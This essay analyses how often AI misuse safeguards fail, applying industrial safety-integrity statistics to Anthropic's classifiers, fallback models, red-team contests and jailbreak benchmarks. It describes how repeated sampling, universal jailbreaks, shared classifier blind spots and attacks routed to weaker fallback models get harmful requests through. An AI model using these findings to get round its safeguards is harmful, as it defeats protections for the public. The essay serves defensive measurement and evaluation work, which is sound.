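Anthropic chose a different compromise for Fable 5. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. The nearest engineering equivalent is a degraded mode, such as a car that limits its engine power after a fault but still gets the driver home. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Opus 4.8 was also a capable substitute, ranking second on a general index of model ability cited in *Behold Mythos!*, four points behind Fable 5.

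Fallback is also less disruptive for agents. In the tests Anthropic published with Fable 5.1, the model scored zero on computer-use tasks where the safeguards intervened. In most of the other tests, a fallback model took over and finished the task, which is closer to what the aircraft needs. Agents still lose some performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9 per cent.

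As a safety measure, fallback works only if the second model is much less dangerous. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 because that model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Developers have to judge the danger separately for each subject. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less dangerous in that field, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

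The fallback model also needs its own safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reads Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 as showing that every successful attack in the company's own tests ran on the fallback model. If so, an attacker who trips the classifier reaches a model that is easier to attack, though less capable. It would be a mistake to test only the main model and assume that the safeguard has worked once the request goes to the fallback.

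### Suspending some users and trusting others

All the responses so far let the user try again at once. Only suspending the account limits the number of attempts, much as some plant trips stay latched until an operator resets them. But the base rate makes suspension risky. If the invented service banned everyone at their first block, and each request came from a different person, it would ban about 50 innocent people for every harmful user. Waiting for several blocks could still ban innocent people, because false blocks do not fall at random. A toxicologist, for example, may trigger the classifier every working day. Suspension therefore needs evidence beyond a count of flags, such as a review of what the person was trying to do. It also works poorly against organized groups. Anthropic notes that those who copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers often use thousands of fake accounts.

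Vetted access, by contrast, loosens the safeguards for people the company has checked. Anthropic was already doing this on a small scale in May 2025, when its staff manually reviewed an organization's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security before exempting users from some classifiers. With Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic extended the idea to a separate version of the model. The first users were cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a separate programme for biologists, which would leave the cybersecurity safeguards in place because their work did not require lifting them. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams could apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several models through its Cyber Verification Program.

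This is probably the best answer for the hospital administrator, but only if the hospital applied before the attack. The hospital's location may matter too, since in September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. Vetted users can also misuse their access. Another option is to restrict the task. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Pogorelec reports that enterprise customers can use Claude Security without joining the verification programme.

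### Where the harm goes

The case for refusal is that a developer can control what its own model contributes, but little else. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. If that is right, refusing leaves such a person with worse tools wherever else they look, which is a reason to refuse even if it doesn't stop them.

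The case for blocking a request weakens when the same help is easy to find elsewhere. In the June 2026 case, weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration, so blocking the request on Fable 5 alone would mostly have changed which model answered it. Blocking might also have made the person harder to catch. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, but it cannot see what a user does on another company's model.

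Legitimate users also switch to other systems or go without help. If the hospital loses its records because the administrator got no help, a count of jailbreaks won't include that loss, because the safeguard worked as specified. A developer that tracks only harmful answers will therefore tend to make its safeguards too strict, while one that tracks only complaints will tend to make them too lax.

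Refusal is easier to defend the harder the model's help is to replace and the longer the user can wait. It is therefore easier to defend in most advanced pathogen research than in routine cyberdefence, where help is widely available and users need it now. Anthropic's changes since June fit this pattern fairly well, since it now lets all Fable users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still requires vetting for most biology research.

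## Measuring how often the safeguard fails

Testing has to establish whether the safeguard meets the target in its specification. A tester sends *n* harmful requests, counts the *k* that the system fulfils, and takes *k*/*n* as an estimate of the probability of failure on demand (PFD). AI researchers call this fraction the *attack success rate* when the requests come with a jailbreak. If the system fulfils five of 10,000 requests, the estimate is 0.0005, which is in the PFD band for SIL 3. In process plants, according to Lundteigen and Rausand, SIL 3 is for last lines of defence, such as the isolation of oil wells.

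The comparison is justified for very few misuse safeguards. Five failures in 10,000 tests is a small count, and another 10,000 tests of the same safeguard might easily produce two or eight. The estimated failure rate also depends on which requests the tester sends, how often an attacker may try again, and who decides whether an answer was harmful.

### From a count to a bound

A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly lie from the estimate. For rare failures, researchers often use the Clopper–Pearson method. To get an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, the tester finds the failure probability at which *k* or fewer failures in *n* tests would happen only 5 per cent of the time. For five failures in 10,000 tests, that probability is about 0.00105. SIL 3 requires a PFD below 0.001, so the tests narrowly fail to demonstrate it, even though the observed rate of 0.0005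 is below that limit.

With no failures at all, the calculation is short. If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. If a safeguard has no failures in 3,000 independent tests, its PFD is below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, because a safeguard with a PFD of 0.001 or higher would pass all 3,000 tests at most one time in 20. The table applies the same method to each grade.

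| Grade | PFD must be below | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | about 30 | about 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | about 300 | about 1,050 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 10,500 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 105,000 |

Passing the numerical test would not be enough to earn a SIL, because a SIL also requires following the design and checking rules described earlier. There is a separate dispute about whether a jailbreak can have a failure probability at all.

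A test that finds no failures doesn't establish a minimum failure rate either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when no sample is harmful, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero. The tester therefore cannot tell a safeguard that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 requests.

All these bounds assume that the tests are independent draws from the requests the safeguard will face. Sending 30 questions in 100 slightly different wordings each makes 3,000 tests, but if the safeguard handles all the wordings of a question alike, the tester learns little more than from 30 tests. Reusing test data is also a problem, because a developer who adjusts a classifier until it passes a set of attacks has partly fitted it to that set. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this by splitting labelled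 examples into three groups: one for generating candidate instructions for the guardrail, one for choosing among them and bounding the share of attacks they miss, and one used only for the final evaluation.

FAR.AI's test of Claude Fable 5 meets the assumption unusually well because its software assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random. None was universal, so by the rule of three, at most about 3 in 1,000 jailbreaks from that software would be universal against Fable 5. The bound does not cover jailbreaks from other sources. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the result "not a certificate of safety" and adds that jailbreaking expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold on some models.

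### Demands per day

At 1,000 harmful requests a day, a safeguard with a PFD of 0.001 lets through an average of one a day, or about 0.04 an hour. That is about 4,000 times the SIL 1 limit for frequent demands, which is 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. For a function that rarely has to act, the same PFD would be on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

At 1,000 demands a day, the safeguard would get under the SIL 1 limit only if its PFD were below about 0.00000024. Showing this would take about 12.5 million tests without a failure.

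A safeguard with a high PFD can also let through little harm if demands are rare. The invented service in the previous section missed one harmful request in 100, a PFD ten times as high as 0.001, but it received only 100 a day, so it also let through one a day.

A safeguard's failure rate becomes harder to measure once it is in use. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the SIL that a designer claims before installation from the SIL that the function achieves, which engineers work out from operating experience and failure reports. When a shutdown valve fails to close, the overpressure usually leaves a trace. But a fulfilled harmful request looks like any other conversation unless someone recognizes it, so the worst failures may be missing from both the count of failures and the count of harmful requests. Engineers can count blocked requests in production logs, but they can't tell from the logs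 alone what share of the harmful requests the safeguard caught.

### Repeated tries

The earlier example of an attacker who sends 100 requests follows a general formula. If each of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If a safeguard fails with probability 0.001 per try, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 tries, 63 per cent in 1,000, and 95 per cent in 3,000. The last figure comes from the same calculation as the rule of three, under which a developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.001. If the rate were 0.001, an attacker who made that many tries would probably get through.

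Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried this without any jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, which gave no harmful answers when asked once per request. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, with the wording unchanged, a grading model judged at least one answer harmful for half the requests. The two results are consistent, because no failures in 50 tests shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 6 per cent. If every request had the same chance of producing a harmful answer, a rate of 0.7 per cent per try would be enough to produce one for half the requests within 100 tries.

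In practice, requests differ in difficulty. Imagine that one request in 100 succeeds on 10 per cent of tries and the other 99 never succeed. The average is still 0.001 per try, but after 1,000 tries on each request, the attacker has answers to about 1 per cent of them, not 63 per cent. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. If *S*ₙ is the share of requests that an attacker has broken after *n* tries each, they predict the share after a larger number *N* as

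*S*_N = 1 − (1 − *S*ₙ) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α depends on how unevenly successes are spread across requests, and it is small when many requests are nearly unbreakable. If 20 per cent of requests break within 100 tries, the formula predicts that 68 per cent will break within 1,000 tries when α is 0.4, and 36 per cent when α is 0.1. Assuming that every request has the same chance of breaking on each try would give 89 per cent.

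Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success rates at 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction, while a simpler method was off by 12.04. They warn that the fitted values apply only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. They also found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed by the fifteenth try, so testing with only one try can misidentify which attack is more dangerous. The method treats tries as independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than it predicts.

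An attacker who needs many detailed answers is less likely to get them all. Sharma and colleagues describe a project with several steps, in which the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the success rate of the best participant in Anthropic's contest. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The researchers call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because it makes nearly all the steps succeed together.

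### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' January 2025 paper describes two systems. About 183 active participants attacked the one in the contest for an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). That system was robust, but it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The researchers then built a second safeguard against chemical weapons misuse that needed less computation, and tested it on thousands of automatically generated jailbreak attempts. The success rate was 86 per cent with refusal training alone and fewer than 5 per cent with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. Contest participants never attacked this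 second system, so the low refusal rate and the contest's thousands of hours of testing apply to different safeguards.

In another of their tests, which used a sample of prompts from the contest, a model with refusal training and no classifiers failed only about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent on the generated attempts. Many participants had changed their requests so much that even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16 per cent of the time. The generated set excluded attempts that failed on such a model. The two tests also used different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and different scoring rules, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of prompts, so neither figure is the failure rate of refusal training in general.

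A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. The first has separate input and output classifiers, like the 2025 design. The second has one classifier that reads the reply together with the request. The third has a small classifier that passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The fourth, meant for production, replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

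| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Found per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

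A jailbreak counts as high-risk if, on more than five of eight target questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found one such jailbreak, but none that answered all eight questions.

One jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is a rate of about 0.000005. This is not a PFD, because it counts techniques rather than fulfilled requests, and the attempts include every false start in the search for them. A PFD that low would be better than the SIL 4 band. The technique works on at least six of the eight questions, so for someone who has it, the PFD on those eight questions is at least 0.75.

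The improvement between the first system and the last is also less certain than it looks in the table. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with scoring guides. These changes should have made the later tests harder to withstand, which supports the claim of progress. The evidence of improvement is much clearer for the computation required, which fell by a factor of more than 40 between the second system and the fourth.

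Results also depend on who is attacking. In the bounty programme, no jailbreak got the third system to answer every question in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### A public benchmark and its judge

The MLCommons benchmark compares models on common tests instead of tracking one developer's safeguards. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight models whose weights anyone can download. They sent each prompt first as written and then with jailbreaks. The share of violating answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the *resilience gap*.

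The gap differed by model size. It was about 21 points among the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer violating answers under attack than without it. Those three may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to interpret the altered requests, and the benchmark results don't show which. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported a larger drop for an earlier version of the benchmark, averaging 19.81 points across 39 text models. Maple and colleagues caution against reading the change as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all differ between the two versions.

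Some of the category figures rest on very few answers. For violent crimes, the rate without a jailbreak was 1.56 per cent, or 3 violating answers out of 192 (24 prompts on each of eight models). The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.5 per cent and is, if anything, too narrow, because the eight models received the same 24 prompts. Under attack the rate was 16.67 per cent, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

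The larger problem is the judge, a group of language models that decides whether each answer violates the standard. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4 per cent of violating answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers as violating. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, it would report violations in at least 37.9 per cent of any model's answers, even if the model never failed. The reported rates are much lower, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the labelled set. That makes the results more credible, but it also means that nobody can use the published error rates to correct them.

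Nguyen and colleagues show that a jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on the grading method. They tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small models and graded the answers in three ways. One jailbreak succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to a method that looks only for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7 per cent of the time according to a model that grades how specific and convincing the answer is. The researchers reviewed 50 of one model's answers to that jailbreak and found that 31 merely restated the request. No method was always the strictest. Another jailbreak succeeded 37.3 per cent of the time according to the grading model but never according to the third method, a trained classifier.

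The judge's accuracy matters even more when failures are rare. Suppose a safeguard has a PFD of 0.001 and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe answers. In 10,000 tests there would be about ten real failures and 100 false alarms. People can check the flagged answers by hand, but they are unlikely to read the other 9,900 or so, which contain any failures the judge missed. If the judge missed 16.4 per cent of failures, 3,000 tests with no recorded failures would put the upper bound on the PFD at about 0.0012 instead of 0.001.

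### Attackers of rising skill

If the failure rate depends on the attacker, a tester can report several rates. NWQuantum's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a method that simulates three levels of attacker skill. At the lowest level, the software draws questions at random. At the next, each question follows a related one, as in a real conversation. At the highest, the software chooses each question based on the conversation so far. A language model judges the answers, and the researchers calculate Clopper–Pearson bounds for each level.

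For a weakly protected model, the lower bound is the more informative figure. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, 2025) reports lower bounds as high as 70 per cent for the worst model, which NWQuantum's article identifies as DeepSeek-R1, on questions about cybercrime. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had lower risks. These are 2025 models, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking. The method's guarantee covers only conversations that the simulation could generate, but testers who use it must state which attacker a failure rate applies to. A developer could publish a table of PFD bounds for the threat actors in its specification, with one bound for a casual user and another for a persistent one.

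### Why the layers do not multiply

Two classifiers that each miss one jailbreak in 100 show how much common cause failures matter. If their misses were independent, both would miss one in 10,000. Now let a tenth of each classifier's misses come from a blind spot that they share. The chance that both miss is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or roughly one in 900. Engineers call the shared fraction, here 0.1, the *beta factor*. The second classifier still helps, but it cuts the failure rate by a factor of about nine instead of 100, and the shared blind spot accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

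The correct product uses each layer's failure rate on the attacks that have already beaten the others. Sharma and colleagues' sample of contest prompts allows a rough calculation. Refusal training alone let through 14 per cent. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5 per cent. So the input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that beat refusal training, and the output classifier missed one in four of those that beat both:

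0.14 × 1/7 × 1/4 = 0.005

If a tester measured the output classifier alone, on ordinary harmful requests, it would probably miss far fewer than one in four. Multiplying by that lower rate would make the whole system look safer than it is.

One engineering remedy is to use channels that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this in about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other, and the probe combined with one classifier stopped more attacks than the two classifiers together. All had learned from similar data, so the difference presumably comes from their different inputs. Correlated scores are only indirect evidence of shared misses, but the better combined result also suggests that the probe and the classifier share fewer of them.

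How often the safeguard fails also depends on how its layers are arranged. Lundteigen and Rausand describe redundancy by how many channels must work. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can perform the function alone, whereas a two-out-of-two arrangement needs both, so a single failure defeats the function. Separate input and output classifiers resemble a one-out-of-two arrangement, since either can block. Anthropic's newer two-stage design is closer to two-out-of-two, because an exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Anthropic compensates by making the first stage, a probe, oversensitive. The probe escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system refuses less than a hundredth of that.

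*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger attack got most requests past layered safeguards that had stopped every attack in one test.

The common cause may also be in the software around the models, like the code that failed during Anthropic's contest. If two classifiers depend on the same code to cut off a reply, a fault in that code disables both, however differently they were trained. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system end to end to find such bugs.

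## Whether a jailbreak can have a failure probability at all

The estimates in the previous section assume that a safeguard fails with some probability when a harmful request arrives. Some engineers would object because the failure probabilities in IEC 61508 are for parts that wear out, and nothing wears out when someone jailbreaks a model.

### The argument against a number

Engineers can count how often similar shutdown valves stick and calculate a failure rate from that. The same method works for the servers that run a misuse classifier.

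A programming error has no random failure rate, because the failures it causes are systematic. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a page in a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces an ISO definition under which a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once its conditions are met.

IEC 61508 therefore has engineers calculate the rate of random failures and use prescribed development methods to guard against systematic failures. Part 7, the standard's overview of techniques, lists such methods in two annexes, including structured specifications, inspections and coding standards.

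A jailbreak looks much more like a programming error than a random hardware failure such as a stuck valve. The weakness has been there since training, and only a change to the system removes it. An input that worked yesterday will usually work today. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and adds that trying to do so does not help find the design problems behind systematic failures.

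Aviation treats ordinary software similarly. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out that developing a program to a given level under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not imply a failure rate. They give two examples in which a long clean record gives no warning of failure. In the first, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for about 35,000 hours without failing, and then fails on leap day in 2020. In the second, a counter works 65,535 times and fails on the next run.

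### Random inputs to a program that is not random

The statistician Bev Littlewood has argued since the 1970s that software can have a failure probability. In the mailing-list exchange *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) suggests speaking of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". The program responds to a given input the same way every time, but nobody knows which inputs it will receive or which of them will make it fail.

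Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, expresses the resulting PFD as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

PFD = Σ *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

*P*(*x*) is the probability that a demand consists of input *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on that input and 0 if it does not. The probabilities *P*(*x*) make up the *operational profile*. Every *F*(*x*) is fixed, but the PFD is still a probability if demands arrive according to the profile.

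The same program can therefore have different PFDs for different users. In an example Zhao cites, the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. A user whose questions resembled those in the first test would see about 9 per cent of answers fail, compared with about 45 per cent for a user whose questions resembled those in the second.

The number of faults, by contrast, is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao describes a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each showed up roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years would prevent ten failures over the same period.

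### What IEC accepts as statistical evidence

Annex D of Part 7 applies this reasoning to *pre-developed software*, such as an existing operating system or compiler. It is guidance, not a requirement, and it states how much failure-free use supports each grade.

| Grade | Demands without failure, 95% confidence | Demands without failure, 99% confidence | Hours without failure in high-demand or continuous use, 95% confidence |
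|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion |

The annex's numbers of demands at 95 per cent confidence are ten times those in the previous section because it uses the strict end of each band. For example, 30,000 clean demands show that the PFD is below 0.0001, although SIL 3 only requires it to be below 0.001. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) criticize the table for giving a range at each grade when users only need an upper limit on the PFD.

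The evidence counts only if it comes from the identical version of the software, run under an operational profile similar to that of the planned use. The runs must be independent with respect to the cause of failure, and more than 100 of them must have finished without a failure. There must also be a reliable way to detect failures. These conditions can rule out most of the available data. In one of IEC's examples, a program has run 7.5 million times, but the assessor estimates that only one run in 100 qualifies and so counts 75,000.

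In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) uses these principles to answer Daniels and Tudor. Each run has to start from the same state, and its chance of success must not depend on earlier runs. If engineers reset the memory before each run, the counter never builds up to its limit. If the program has never processed a leap day, tests on other dates give no confidence that it will do so correctly. Ladkin agrees with them that nobody should simply look up a number in the table, though he says clients often want to.

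The main software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, needed a PFD no worse than 0.001. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 letter, statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Demands on a reactor protection system may be a year apart, so the outcome of one is unlikely to affect the next.

A failure can therefore be systematic and still have a probability. Whether a jailbreak has one depends on who is sending the requests.

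### When an attacker chooses the input

The table applies Annex D's main conditions to a misuse safeguard. IEC did not write these conditions for chat assistants, so the comparison is an interpretation.

| Condition | People who simply ask for harmful help | People who attack the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Identical version | Holds until the next update | Holds until the next update |
| Similar operational profile | Plausible if testers sample real requests | Fails, because attackers look for inputs nobody has tested |
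| Independent runs | Roughly true across different people | Fails, because each attempt builds on earlier ones |
| Reliable detection of failures | Depends on the judge | Harder, because attackers may disguise the exchange |

Suppose a safeguard fails on one in 1,000 ordinary harmful requests. Then someone publishes a jailbreak that works 75 per cent of the time. The PFD now depends on how many harmful requests use it:

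| Share of harmful requests that use the jailbreak | PFD |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| 1% | about 0.0085 |
| 10% | about 0.076 |
| All | 0.75 |

Judged by the PFD bands alone, the safeguard has dropped from SIL 2 to no SIL grade, although nobody has changed it. The original tests were correct for the profile at the time, but that profile has since changed.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues described this problem in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993). Attackers abandon methods that fail and invent others that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined, so the operational profile keeps changing. After a first breach, many more may follow with little effort. When they do, breaches cluster, and a yearly average poorly predicts how many will occur in the next month.

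They did not think this ruled out probability, though. To the owner, a newly invented attack looks much like a freak accident, since nobody anticipated either input. Zhao is more cautious and treats reliability and security as separate questions, so a low failure rate in normal use does not replace an argument about attackers.

### Randomness inside the model

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal the first time and harmful help the second. A systematic failure is defined as one that occurs with probability 1, and a jailbreak does not always meet that definition. *F*(*x*) in Zhao's formula can therefore be any value between 0 and 1.

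Random sampling does not make a jailbreak a random hardware failure, because IEC's definition of those requires physical degradation. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, an engineer raises the similar case of a stray photon changing a bit in a computer's memory, which is random but involves no degradation in the usual sense. Like the changed bit, sampling in a language model fits neither IEC's definition of a random hardware failure nor its definition of a systematic failure.

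The weakness comes from training, and the randomness affects when it shows. If a developer removed the randomness, the safeguard would give the same result every time for a given prompt, and for some prompts it might always fail.

Sampling does make it easy to measure the probability that a particular prompt succeeds. If a tester sends the same prompt to the same version of the system, in a new conversation each time, the tries come close to meeting Ladkin's conditions. By the rule of three, 300 tries without a safeguard failure would put the prompt's success rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

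The result may not hold for another wording of the same request. Zhao cites a study in which changing only the format of prompts changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. The study didn't measure refusals, but it shows how much a model's output can depend on details that don't affect a prompt's meaning.

### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers often count failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and colleagues argued that operating time is usually the wrong measure for security, because a system that nobody attacks could run forever without a breach. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which may include money, hours, skill and practice on a different system.

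If *E* is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach, the chance that the system withstands an attack of effort *e* is

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

In the simplest case, each additional hour of attack has the same small chance λ of success, so *R*(*e*) = exp(−λ*e*). The attacker's search can be random in this sense even if every input always gives the same result, because the attacker does not know in advance which inputs will work.

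Suppose a new jailbreak takes 2,000 hours of work on average. A 100-hour attack then has about a 5 per cent chance of success, and a 2,000-hour attack about 63 per cent. If all attackers together put in 1,000 hours a month, they will find a new jailbreak about every two months. Littlewood and colleagues kept these two calculations separate because the effort needed depends mainly on the system, while the effort spent each month depends on who wants to break it.

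An attacker's chance of success per hour may not stay constant. It may fall as attackers run out of their best ideas, which they tend to try first, but it may also rise as they learn from failed attempts. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might roughly cancel out, but left the question to experiments. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues followed up in *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995) with two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

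The simplest model also treats hours from different attackers as interchangeable. The 183 or so active participants in Anthropic's contest put in about 26 hours each, which is equivalent in this model to one person working for 4,720 hours. But one person could develop an idea over months, while 183 people may all try the same obvious ideas in their first week. Daniels and Tudor make a similar objection about software testing, that running a million copies of a program for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours.

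### How far testing can go

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much anyone can conclude from testing without failures. Suppose a program has run for time *t*₀ without failing, and an assessor has no prior opinion about its reliability. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

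A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of failing before it has run for that long again. Demonstrating a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of testing without a failure.

The formula can also give a rough estimate for safeguards if we measure attackers' effort instead of elapsed time. Anthropic's red-teamers attacked its production classifiers for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions. The formula gives similar attackers about a 5 per cent chance of finding one in the next 100 hours, a 50 per cent chance in the next 1,736, and a 91 per cent chance in the next 17,360.

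These figures assume that the attackers' skill and hourly chance of success stay the same, so they would not apply to better-equipped attackers, such as the outside experts who used automated tools against a related Anthropic system.

More testing gives diminishing returns, even when engineers fix each fault they find. In the 1993 paper's data on a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate. The most frequent faults tend to appear early, and the rare ones take longer to find.

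An assessor could make up for limited testing with strong prior confidence, but that confidence needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini show that to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, the assessor must essentially have believed that figure beforehand.

A good record with the same development methods is surprisingly weak evidence that the next product will meet its target. If *n* previous products all met their targets, and the assessor started with no opinion about the methods, the chance that the next one will do so is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a one in seven chance of missing its target. This also weakens IEC's case for relying on prescribed methods, since following them is not strong evidence that a product has reached a demanding grade.

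### Whether every safeguard can be broken

Littlewood and colleagues also asked whether unlimited effort always leads to a breach. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of rules cannot prove every mathematical truth.

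Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers the statement that no program of length *n* or less can produce a given prompt. This is true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose a guardrail could verify it for one of them when *n* is very large. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and print it. But that program would be shorter than *n*, which contradicts the verified statement. The guardrail therefore cannot verify some true statements about prompts.

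The conclusion about jailbreaks does not follow from this argument alone. The guardrail cannot verify a certain statement about the length of programs, but that statement is not about whether a prompt is harmful. If false blocks don't matter, a guardrail that blocks everything is also a simple counterexample, because it is finite and no harmful prompt gets past it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no algorithm can block every dangerous program an AI agent might try to run without also blocking some safe ones. It also argues that any finite blacklist will miss some dangerous programs. These results are about programs, not chat requests, but they suggest that a safeguard may have to block some harmless requests to avoid dangerous failures.

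Even if every useful safeguard has a jailbreak, that does not determine its PFD. The IBM faults that showed up once in 5,000 years were also present in the software, but most users never encountered them. Vassilev's proof gives no method for finding an adversarial prompt and no estimate of how long the search would take. He advises making new exploits require more resources to find than attackers have, so effort is again the important quantity.

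### Why the prescribed methods do not help much

If testing cannot justify a failure probability, IEC's usual alternative is to control how engineers develop the software. That is also difficult for safeguards based on deep neural networks, the type of program behind today's language models. Ladkin wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* (July 2025) that nobody he knew working on the third edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for such a network to meet Part 3, which covers software. This is one expert's account of his colleagues' views, not a committee decision.

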